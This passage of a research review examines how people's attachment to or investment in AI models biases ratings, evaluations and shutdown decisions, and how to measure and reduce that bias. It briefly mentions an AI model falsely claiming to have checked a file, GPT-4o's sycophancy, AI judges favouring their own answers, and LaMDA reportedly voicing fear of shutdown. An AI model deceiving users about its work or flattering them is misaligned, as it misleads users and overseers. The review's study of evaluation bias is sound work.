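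One study simulated biased raters by labeling the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. On a test covering 29 biases, the original model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After normal training on these labels, it did so about 1.7% of the time, and after training with a correction for the bias, 67.6% of the time.

The correction worked only for biases the judging model could recognize. Performance improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model detected most accurately, and by one point or less for the four it detected barely better than chance.

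Attachment would probably be hard to detect, because an attached rater may choose the warmer of two sensible answers, as someone with no attachment might also do. A judge would need to know the rater's history with the model to tell the difference. By contrast, a judge could recognize the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have already invested in it, from the wording of an answer. Horter and colleagues included that fallacy in a smaller test. They also warn that overriding people's stated preferences can be paternalistic, and this concern is stronger when the preference is a matter of taste.

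### How large the risk is for different raters

Attachment poses the least risk with anonymous contract annotators, who have little reason to grow fond of a model, so b should be close to zero. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset that Wang and colleagues released. Three to five of them judged each pair independently, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best. One annotator unusually fond of some style would have had little influence.

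This procedure does not remove a taste that most annotators share. If two of three annotators have grown used to the same style, the neutral one looks like the outlier. Wang and colleagues noticed that annotators from one vendor tended to express strong preferences and those from another mild ones. They suggest the first vendor may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, although the two groups also judged different kinds of prompts. Shared habits like these seem more likely to be a problem than attachment.

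User ratings carry a greater risk, because users know which product they are rating and some have used it for years. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. If both come from the same model, a general fondness for ChatGPT doesn't favor either answer, but a fondness for its usual voice favors the one that sounds more like it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that there are too many of these comparisons for experts to check.

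A thumbs up offers less protection against this bias, because the user judges one answer on its own. Attached users may also rate answers more often. If 5% of users were attached and gave feedback ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 34% of it, which is more than the 31% that reverses the result in the worked example. Nobody has published the real figures.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on a million conversations with its assistant, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction. The answers it scored highest were often emotional, and many were farewells. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. People with no attachment to an assistant also react to a kind goodbye, so this is evidence about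 affectionate feedback rather than about attached users.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because a user who holds a false belief may favor the answer that shares it. Attached users may also write in recognizable ways, and the relevant share of attached raters is the share among people who send similar prompts. For messages that mostly come from lonely users late at night, that share could be far above 31% even if it is tiny overall.

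Personalizing a model for a single user removes the protection that other raters provide. If the woman with the customized assistant adds one point to answers in its familiar voice, the learned gap in the worked example becomes +0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.1, her assistant would give the worse answer 99.9% of the time. The fixed bonus b still cancels when she compares two of its answers, so the effect depends on which features she is fond of.

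One person's choices are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. The researchers tested their models only on strong preferences, which were more consistent. Testing this way is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would keep any strong preference that came from attachment.

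However, a personalized assistant is supposed to learn its user's tastes, so it has gone wrong only if the 0.3 points reflect accuracy or safety rather than just other people's tastes. Any harm would mostly affect the woman, unless the developer also used her ratings to train a model for everyone else.

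## How developers and users judge a model they are invested in

A person can affect a model without supplying any of its training data. Developers choose which tests to run, interpret the results and decide when a model is ready. Users can make it harder for developers to withdraw a model.

### Between the first test and the release

A developer who has spent a month training a model to flatter people less will naturally test it for flattery before helping decide whether to release it. If she is attached to the model, she may be slower to think of tests for other faults. A fault that nobody tests for, like GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, is unlikely to delay the release.

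If a transcript shows the model telling a user that it has checked a file it never opened, its developer could read this as deception or blame a badly worded instruction. She may be right to blame the instruction, since she probably knows it better than anyone. But a confusing instruction can also help a bad model pass by accident, and a biased developer will look for confusing instructions only when the model fails.

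A developer can change a model's result by rereading only its failures. Suppose the model must refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, and it refuses 94 out of 100. The developer rereads the six failures, decides that two of the requests were too vague to count, and removes them. The model now passes with 94 out of 98, or 95.9%. If a third of the requests it refused were just as vague, removing those too would have kept its score at about 94%. She could also lower the pass mark after seeing the score, but a colleague would be more likely to notice that.

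The developer may also decide when to stop testing. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a test and she repeats the test only after a failure, the model has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts. She may have a good reason for each repeat, such as a server crash, but she never looks for a reason to repeat a test that the model passed.

Someone with no attachment to the model could make all of these choices because of a deadline or a bonus. Direct evidence about attachment in AI companies is scarce, so studies in other fields that compare the judgments of invested people with those of others are helpful.

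### How therapies do in their inventors' trials

In psychotherapy, the person who invented a treatment often helps to test it. Researcher allegiance is a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is superior, and it is often inferred when the researcher developed the therapy or trained others to use it. Therapists know which therapy they are giving, whereas a drug trial can hide the treatment from the doctors who give it.

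*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The average correlation between researchers' allegiance and the results was .262, so allegiance accounted for roughly 7% of the variation. The correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts favored the idea that allegiance causes bias, so research on allegiance may itself be biased by the researchers' allegiance.

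*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without signs that an author had an allegiance to the therapy being tested. The 240 trials mostly tested therapies against controls such as a waiting list or usual care. The therapies did better in trials with an allegiant author, with a relative odds ratio of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). At that ratio, a therapy that doubled the odds of recovery in other trials would multiply them by 2.62 in trials with an allegiant author.

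The effect varied widely. Dragioti and colleagues grouped the trials into 30 meta-analyses, and in 12 of these the therapy did better in the trials without allegiance. For cognitive behavioral therapy, the most common type, the ratio was 1.07 and not significant. Among the kinds of involvement compared, the ratio was highest, at 2.39, when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. This figure comes from only six meta-analyses, however, and could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.99. An author who had only trained or supervised the therapists made no significant difference.

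### Bias, or a better therapy?

Researchers disagree about why therapies tend to do better in trials run by their supporters. Supporters might interpret the results too favorably or leave disappointing trials unpublished. But they might also have come to support a therapy because it works.

Researchers' allegiance to a therapy might predict its results only because researchers favor the therapies that work better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* They analyzed 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, all of which they considered equally effective. If the explanation were right, allegiance should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation in them, which they regard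 as evidence of bias.

This does not rule out a third possibility, that the inventor's team delivers the therapy better. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of programs for parents, says that a developer's involvement can be a strength because it helps ensure that people deliver a program as the literature describes it. Dragioti and colleagues found an allegiance effect in trials that did not check how well therapists had delivered the therapy (a ratio of 1.54), but not in trials that did (0.99). Perhaps the checks helped outsiders deliver the therapy as well as its inventors, or perhaps the researchers who checked were more careful in general.

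Researchers can also favor their own therapy by comparing it with a weak alternative. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance was more strongly associated with the results when a trial's methods were poor, and differences in the conceptual quality of the two treatments partly explained the association. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes a likely example. In many of the trials it reviewed, the researchers favored a rival of humanistic therapy, and in many, the humanistic group did not receive a genuine version of the treatment. The review warns against treating allegiance as a deliberate attempt to skew results, since people tend to believe in their own ideas.

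An AI developer who compares her model with a competitor's could favor her own, and might not notice even if she wanted to be fair. She knows how to word a request so that her model does well, and may give the competitor's model the same wording without checking whether it suits that model. Her model's higher score would be real, but it would partly reflect her experience with it.

### Supervisors who rate the people they chose

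Employers face a similar problem when a supervisor rates someone she hired. This can reflect escalation bias, the tendency to defend an earlier decision by judging later evidence in its favor. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1988 study by Schoorman in which supervisors at a large public-sector organization rated their employees. Supervisors who had taken part in a hiring decision and agreed with it rated the employee higher than those who had not taken part.

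Schoorman had no independent measure of the employees' performance, so supervisors might have given higher ratings to the people they had wanted because those people were better at the job.

Researchers also disagree about whether supervisors marked down the people they had not wanted. Angelovski and colleagues say that Schoorman found a weaker form of this effect. But Kirkpatrick and Nezlek (1993), in *Escalation of commitment and nonorthogonal analysis of variance*, say that his original analysis did not support it and that a 1991 reanalysis by Schoorman and others, which claimed to find it, was flawed. A laboratory study supports their view. Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, had 210 people choose between two candidates for a sales job and later rate someone's performance. People overrated the candidate they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had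 rejected.

Angelovski and colleagues added an independent measure of performance, which Schoorman lacked. In their experiment, students acting as managers each picked one of six candidates based on a short personality questionnaire. Each manager also received an employee they had not picked and another who had been theirs from the start. The employees answered two open questions about a business case. Managers graded the answers out of 100, knowing who had written each one, while three experts graded them blind.

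| Employee | Experts' average grade | Managers' average grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the manager | 56.0 | 72.0 | +16.0 |
| Passed over by the manager | 56.2 | 62.3 | +6.1 |
| With the manager from the start | 59.9 | 65.0 | +5.1 |

The managers rated everyone about 5 or 6 points higher than the experts did, and gave the person they had picked about another 10 points. The extra 10 points resemble the own-model effect, because they remain after allowing for the quality of the work and the manager's general leniency. But the managers had not trained anyone and had barely had time to grow fond of anyone, so choosing someone was apparently enough to raise that person's rating.

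People who had not made the choice were also biased. Employees who had been with the manager from the start rated the picked colleague 67.1 on average and the passed-over one 53.1, although the experts thought the two had done equally well. If this happens in an AI company, a teammate's second opinion may add little, because the teammate knows which version the lead developer prefers.

The bias towards the person they had picked disappeared in other versions of the experiment, where the managers' pay depended on the experts' grades for their employees or the managers answered the business questions themselves before grading. Managers instead became somewhat harsher on the person they had passed over, although the evidence for this was weak. Among managers who had answered the questions, those who had done better were more biased. Some bias remained even when managers earned more for matching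 the experts' grades.

One possible mechanism is that people look harder at evidence that suits them. Kramer and Maas studied this in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias* (2020) with managers who read a performance report on an employee whose promotion they had recommended or opposed. A developer with hundreds of transcripts to read has plenty of opportunity to read selectively.

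Liking also affects judgment. Angelovski and colleagues cite research by Robbins and DeNisi in which a supervisor's feelings about an employee influenced ratings of character more than ratings of work that was easier to judge objectively. These feelings also seemed to grow over time, so a developer who likes her model might rate its honesty more generously the longer she works on it.

### An inside and an outside view of Anthropic

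Few comparisons of inside and outside judgments exist for AI companies, but one recent case is unusually detailed. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. However, it also wrote that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible.

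In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report had understated the acceleration. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

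METR's estimate was uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On one index of benchmarks, improvement sped up by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

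Attachment does not obviously explain the gap between the two accounts. Developers who were proud of a model would be more likely to exaggerate how much it helped them than to understate it. A company also has commercial reasons not to announce that it may have crossed a warning threshold. And METR had some newer evidence, because it kept working at Anthropic until late October.

Even people with the same evidence could have disagreed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so it is hard for anyone else to judge which side interpreted the evidence better.

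METR had raised a different concern in May. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which dealt with an earlier Anthropic report, cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like one Anthropic had used. People who work with a model every day may therefore misjudge what it can do, even if they have no emotional reason to.

Independent reruns of a developer's tests would be easier to interpret than two readings of private data. But a rerun can also give a lower score because the outsiders used worse prompts or allowed the model fewer attempts, so a lower score alone would not show that the developer had been biased.

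### What insiders notice

People who know a model well have an advantage over outsiders because they remember how it used to behave. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers noticed a change in GPT-4o that the company's measurements and small user trial had missed. An outsider using the new version for the first time might have found it pleasant and had no reason to suspect anything.

Users can notice changes as well. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, studied people in close relationships with chatbots and found that an update could disrupt the behavior these people were used to. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may notice that it has become colder or more evasive before the change shows up in benchmark results. Developers who dismissed all such complaints as attachment would lose useful information.

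Inside knowledge matters most when a developer is testing whether a model can do something dangerous. Someone who knows which prompts and tools bring out the model's best performance might get it to complete a cyberattack that an outsider would conclude it couldn't. In that case, the insider's higher score is safer to rely on. METR's assessment also depended on inside knowledge, since the evaluators needed Anthropic's data and interviews with its staff.

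Familiarity with a model helps people notice when it changes, but can distort their judgment of whether the change is an improvement. A user who has grown used to flattery may correctly notice that a new version flatters her less, and then call it worse. A developer may notice that her model has become more cautious and regret it, even if the caution prevents harm. Blind ratings can help check these judgments, but a tester who sees only isolated answers may miss a gradual change across many conversations.

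### Refusing to turn off a system

People who chose a model may be reluctant to give it up once it is in use. Company directors face a similar decision when a chief executive they hired performs badly. *The impact of hiring directors' choice‐supportive bias and escalation of commitment* (Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues, 2020) argues that directors who took part in the hiring become more committed to such an executive, and its data from 73 directors point to a bias of this kind. Similarly, a manager who argued for releasing a model might wait too long to withdraw it, because withdrawing it would mean admitting she was wrong.

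Knox and colleagues describe a different reason for reluctance, the desire to protect the system. They suggest that an AI companion can trigger this desire by seeming vulnerable, afraid or in need. Its users might then campaign for it to have rights, or press a company to remove restrictions that seem cruel to them but keep other people safe.

People discussing AI safety often ask whether a system would let people turn it off. Knox and colleagues also ask whether people who empathize with a system would be willing to turn it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. They call this the empathic shutdown problem and compare it to the way people sometimes protect a relative they know has committed a crime.

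The empathic shutdown problem can therefore arise even when people judge the system correctly. A developer who excuses her model's failures is mistaken about the model, and better evidence might correct her. But someone who accepts that a companion is dangerous and still refuses to turn it off already has the evidence, so another test result may not change her mind.

Knox and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The experiment in which a robot pleaded with people not to switch it off is suggestive, but nobody in it had reason to think the robot was dangerous. Most real cases would probably be less dramatic, and Knox and colleagues point out that mildly harmful companions could do substantial harm in total if many people refused to give them up. For example, a companion that kept each user awake an extra hour every night might never seem bad enough for any of them to turn it off.

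### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People have protested or mourned the loss of much simpler products. Knox and colleagues mention an online protest in 2013, when Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, a virtual pet game. In Japan, owners of AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after repair services ended.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. Many users complained, and some mourned the old model. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

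Lee and colleagues studied the people most likely to feel such a loss. Between October and December 2025, they collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 75,000 members, most of whose companions run on ChatGPT. They also analyzed 43 survey responses and interviewed 13 people. Participants found changes by technology companies, such as new restrictions or a model's retirement, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public.

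Many participants resisted the changes, some by writing instructions to make a new model behave like the old companion and others by recreating the companion on another company's platform. If a company withdrew a model because its personality was harmful, devoted users might rebuild that personality elsewhere. The copy might not share all of the original's faults, though, because it would run on a different model.

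The study cannot show how common such attachment was among people who used GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues recruited from communities devoted to AI companions and only surveyed people who had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months. After removing spam and poor-quality answers, they kept 43 of 502 responses. Many other users may have objected because GPT-4o suited their work, or because a product they paid for had changed without their agreement.

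Lee and colleagues also did not test whether these users misjudged GPT-4o, but they cite earlier research in which users of AI companions reworded requests or overlooked unwanted replies to preserve their idea of the companion. Someone who does this could easily come to believe that the companion is more consistent or considerate than it is. But a user can also miss GPT-4o while seeing its faults clearly.

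The campaign to bring back GPT-4o also provides little evidence about whether people would protect a system they believed was dangerous, because those who wanted it back may have thought it was harmless, or even good for them. OpenAI's decision to restore it shows that users' resistance can affect a withdrawal, though a company might do the same for any product whose paying customers were angry enough.

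### A Google engineer and LaMDA

People inside a company can also feel protective of a model. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became concerned about the well-being of LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots. According to Knox and colleagues, LaMDA had reportedly told him it was afraid of being turned off and wanted to be recognized as a person. Lemoine looked for a lawyer to represent it and campaigned publicly for its rights. In doing so, he revealed confidential information, and Google fired him in 2022.

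Lemoine's case shows how much a person may be willing to risk for an AI system. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because he acted against Google's wishes and the company did not adopt his view. It is also unclear whether his attachment to LaMDA led him to believe it deserved protection or resulted from that belief.

### When concern for a model may be justified

Lemoine's critics could be wrong to treat his concern as a bias. Knox and colleagues accept that some AI systems might deserve protection, but take no position on whether LaMDA did. Others also take the possibility seriously. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic let Eleos AI Research, which studies the moral status of AI, assess the model's potential welfare and its preferences about how people treat it.

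If a model can suffer, a person who objects to turning it off may have noticed something her less attached colleagues missed. People who spend a long time with animals sometimes notice signs of pain that others overlook. However, a chatbot can sound frightened because a company designed it to or because it learned to from human writing, so a user's strong impression that it is suffering is weak evidence that it is. Indifference can be biased too, since a company that would lose money by recognizing a model's interests has a reason to deny that it has any.

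Even if a model deserved moral concern, it might still be dangerous. A person can think that a dog that bites children deserves kind treatment and still agree that it must not run loose. A company could stop offering a model to the public without deleting it, which would answer some of the objections from the model's defenders.

A user who says GPT-4o never gave her bad advice can check this by rereading their conversations. If she says it would be wrong to delete GPT-4o, the quality of its advice does not settle whether she is right, because a model could give terrible advice and still be able to suffer.

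## How to measure the bias and reduce it

To measure how much training an assistant raises the trainer's opinion of it, a researcher needs at least two trainers who rate each other's models as well as their own. A trainer who rereads her own conversations may find bad advice she had forgotten, but that would not show the size of this effect.

### Two trainers and two models

The simplest approach treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

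rating = rater's leniency + model's quality + own-model effect + error

The own-model effect applies only when the rater trained the model. Suppose A and B have each trained an assistant, and each rates both assistants out of ten.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from A | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Ratings from B | 6.5 | 6.9 |

A puts A's model 2 points ahead. Leniency raises both of A's ratings equally, so the gap consists of the difference in quality plus the own-model effect. B puts B's model 0.4 points ahead, and this gap consists of the own-model effect minus the same difference in quality. Adding the two gaps removes quality and leaves the own-model effect twice:

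own-model effect = (8 − 6 − 6.5 + 6.9) / 2 = 1.2 points

If there is no error, A's model is 0.8 points better than B's, and A is 0.3 points more generous in general.

This assumes that A and B favor their own models equally. The same ratings would also fit two equally good models if A favored their own by 2 points and B by 0.4. The average bias is still 1.2 points, but only ratings from people who trained neither model could show which explanation is right.

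Four ratings are also too few. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, so does the error in the estimate, and an estimate of 1.2 could easily be due to chance. With 25 such pairs of trainers, the standard deviation of the error in the estimate would fall to 0.2.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with AI models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. Eight models each answered 620 questions from physicians, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

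Their results also show why a researcher has to account for how leniently a model scores and how good its answers are. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of five, than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It apparently scored harshly overall but still favored its own work. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but that figure overstates its bias because the other judges also ranked those answers highly. Its own ranking was only 0.97 places more favorable than theirs.

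### When a trainer has good reason to prefer her model

An own-model effect of 1.2 points would not prove that A and B are biased. If A likes short answers and B likes detailed ones, each may have trained an assistant that really suits them better. The equation has no separate term for fit, so the own-model effect includes it.

Blind ratings can help measure this bias. Suppose A and B rate the same answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, and the own-model effect falls from 1.2 points to 0.3. Knowing whose model it was probably caused the other 0.9 points. The remaining 0.3 could be because each assistant suits its trainer's preferences, or because A and B recognized their own assistants.

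An objective score can reveal bias in judgments that aren't a matter of taste. If A thinks A's assistant answered 90 out of 100 factual questions correctly and B's answered 80, when both answered 80, a preference for short answers doesn't justify the error. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to test AI models in this way. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better.

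Even a factual mistake in favor of one's own model might have nothing to do with whose model it is. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that AI judges sometimes chose their own wrong answers because they found the question hard. They replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the experiments they repeated, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

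Studies of people need the same control. A trainer who believes a common myth about vitamins may have taught it to her assistant, and she will approve the assistant's answer when it repeats the myth. Her error is a problem for anyone who relies on her ratings, but attachment did not cause it, because she would approve the same answer from a stranger's assistant.

### The missing experiment

Existing studies either let people change a model but had no comparison group, or had a comparison group but used a system that did not learn. A better experiment would put people in groups of three that share one assistant. One person, chosen at random, trains it. Another watches a recording of every correction and its effect. The third first uses the assistant after training. All three then judge the same answers, so a difference in their judgments cannot come from the quality of the model.

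Consumer researchers have used parts of this design. RSM Discovery's *Why customization isn't always positive* describes work by Anne-Kathrin Klesse that compared people who had customized a product with people who received an identical one off the shelf. In *The 'I Designed It Myself' effect in mass customization* (2010), Franke, Schreier and Kaiser report five studies and argue that people value a product more when they know they designed it, apart from any effect of how well it fits or how much effort it took.

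The assistant would have to learn from the trainer's corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a decision-maker less if it asked for their input and then ignored it, so an assistant that failed to learn could make its trainer resentful.

Each participant would judge some answers blind before judging others with labels, because labels would teach them to recognize the assistant. A few labels would be false, so that some trainers would judge a stranger's assistant believing it was their own. The questions would cover facts, such as whether a recipe contains meat, and matters of taste, such as whether the tone is pleasant.

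Half of the groups would finish in one session, and the rest would continue for six weeks, with the trainer looking after the assistant and using it every day. The researchers would measure attachment separately, for example by asking how upset people would be to lose the assistant. They would also need final ratings from people who dropped out early. Otherwise the six-week results would come mostly from people who liked their assistant enough to stay.

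| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attachment distorts judgment | Trainers overrate labeled answers, even on facts; the effect grows over six weeks and is largest in people who would be upset to lose the assistant |
| Psychological ownership distorts judgment | Trainers overrate anything labeled as theirs, even after one session and even when the label is false |
| Familiarity | Trainers and watchers give similar ratings, higher than newcomers', with or without labels |
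| A good fit | Trainers prefer the assistant's tone even when blind, but judge facts as accurately as everyone else |
| Expecting improvement | Trainers and watchers see progress in whichever version has the label "new", even if it is the old one |
| Remembering mistakes | Trainers rate accuracy lower than watchers who saw the same mistakes |

Several of these could be true at once. The experiment would also need many participants. Pelled's corrected estimate of the IKEA effect was 0.38 standard deviations, and a study needs about 110 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Testing whether labels or time change the effect would take more people.

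Participants should also make pairwise comparisons, so that the researchers can train one reward model on the trainers' choices and another on the newcomers'. If the two reward models produced equally accurate assistants, the trainers' bias would have changed their opinions without harming training.

### Does blinding work?

A blind rater can't favor a model because of its name. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) compares LMArena, a public ranking of AI models, to a blind taste test. Users talk to two anonymous models at the same time and vote for the better one. Blinding is easy for short conversations, but it would be hard to hide which assistant someone has used for six weeks.

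Medicine has the most evidence on blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of whether blinding changes trial results. The most convincing comparisons came from 83 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Unblinded assessors saw more benefit, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 50%, unblinded assessors would typically report a cut of 57%.

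The bias seems larger when assessors must use judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, although this estimate comes from one study and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.96. Studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes found almost no effect.

Side effects are an exception. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference, even for subjective harms. One might have expected a bias here too, because an assessor who hopes that a drug works also has a motive to overlook its side effects.

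Labels can also change how people judge writing. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time when they did not know who had written which, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The swapped labels make this convincing evidence of a label effect, because people chose the same passages 13.7 percentage points more often when they were labeled as human-written than when they were labeled as GPT-4's. The study shows that blinding can remove the effect of a label, but it does not measure how large that effect would be for an attached trainer, because none of the participants had trained GPT-4.

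Warning raters about bias would be easier than blinding them, but it may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

### When the style gives a model away

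Removing a model's name does not always hide which model it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. The paper still identified 64 unreleased models on the site, mostly by asking each one what model it was.

An AI judge can sometimes tell from style alone which company's model wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other developers' models, the best AI judges were right at most 35% of the time.

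A judge can favor a familiar style without identifying anyone. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the AI judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias was already present without names, so it probably came from something in the text. But names can matter in other settings. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), AI judges rated texts 8 to 10 percentage points more informative when the texts were falsely labeled as their own.

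We know less about how often blinded raters can still tell which answers came from the AI, and whether this changes their ratings. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and members of the public could tell AI answers from therapists' answers more often than chance, but those who were better at it did not give noticeably different ratings. However, they had no history with the AI. A woman who has read her assistant's jokes every day for six weeks would probably recognize its answers quickly, and she has more reason to care which ones they are.

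A researcher can check the blinding by asking raters, after they have finished, which answers they think came from their own model. If they are usually right, the blinding has failed. This check can mislead, because a proud trainer may guess that the better answer is hers.

Making the answers look alike can reduce this bias, but it can also remove differences that raters care about. In August 2025, while users were protesting the loss of GPT-4o, someone built a website for comparing it blind with GPT-5. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that people who posted their results were split. According to First AI Movers, the site's creator told both models to keep their answers short and unformatted because they were otherwise too easy to tell apart. As a result, someone who loved GPT-4o for its long, lively answers was voting on a different kind of answer.

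Having another model rewrite every answer in the same style would raise the same problem and might introduce errors. It also may not hide the source completely. When Desai and colleagues used AI to rewrite people's texts, the rewriting only partly concealed who had written them.

### Changing who judges and what they judge

A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking people who did not train a model to judge it. Research on therapists' allegiance gives some reason to expect this to help. But newcomers don't know where the model tends to fail, so trainers could look for faults and propose tests while other people score the answers. The scorers should not know which version the trainers prefer, because Angelovski's experiment showed that colleagues can pick up a manager's bias.

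Rotating raters between models limits how long anyone spends with one model, and so how attached they can become. But the developer has to pay to train raters again and loses people who would notice gradual changes. Rotation also doesn't help with a bias that raters carry with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers may move between labeling harmful content and comparing answers, so strain from one job could affect the other. A developer could detect drifting standards by slipping the same old answers into each month's work and checking whether the scores change.

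Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to excuse a failure afterwards. A team would write down the pass mark, the number of attempts and the grounds for discarding a question before anyone saw a result. This takes little effort, but it makes a badly chosen test awkward to correct later.

Judges can still apply written criteria unevenly. Ansari's AI judges favored their own answers by 1.26 places with no scoring criteria, about as much as with five. People who rated summaries for one OpenAI dataset often disagreed despite having detailed instructions. Their agreement was 0.50 for factual accuracy and only 0.31 for how well a summary read, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures somewhat understate the agreement because most ratings were near the top of the rating scale.

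Testing a model on new cases keeps a trainer from judging it by the mistakes she has already corrected. Fell's energy agents, for example, did well on revised answers but were less reliable on new scenarios. On LMArena, users constantly supply new questions, which Findeis says partly protects against models that do well only on a known test. Someone has to write the new cases and keep them secret, and the cases must resemble the model's intended use.

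Objective checks leave less room for sentiment. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that knowing who received a treatment is unlikely to bias a count of deaths. A developer can similarly run a program to see whether it works, but can't use such a test to find out whether an answer was kind. Findeis gave AI judges tools for running code and searching the web, which often, but not always, improved their judgments.

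Outside evaluators have no history with the model, but they need access, time and money, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed. AI judges are a cheaper option, provided that the model being tested isn't one of them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used AI judges to compare answers on behalf of simulated users. When the researchers repeated the test without GPT-5.1 as a judge, GPT-5.1 won less than half of its comparisons with a smaller model for two kinds of user. The researchers think GPT-5.1's votes for its own answers had probably helped it in the first test.

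### Correcting the ratings afterwards

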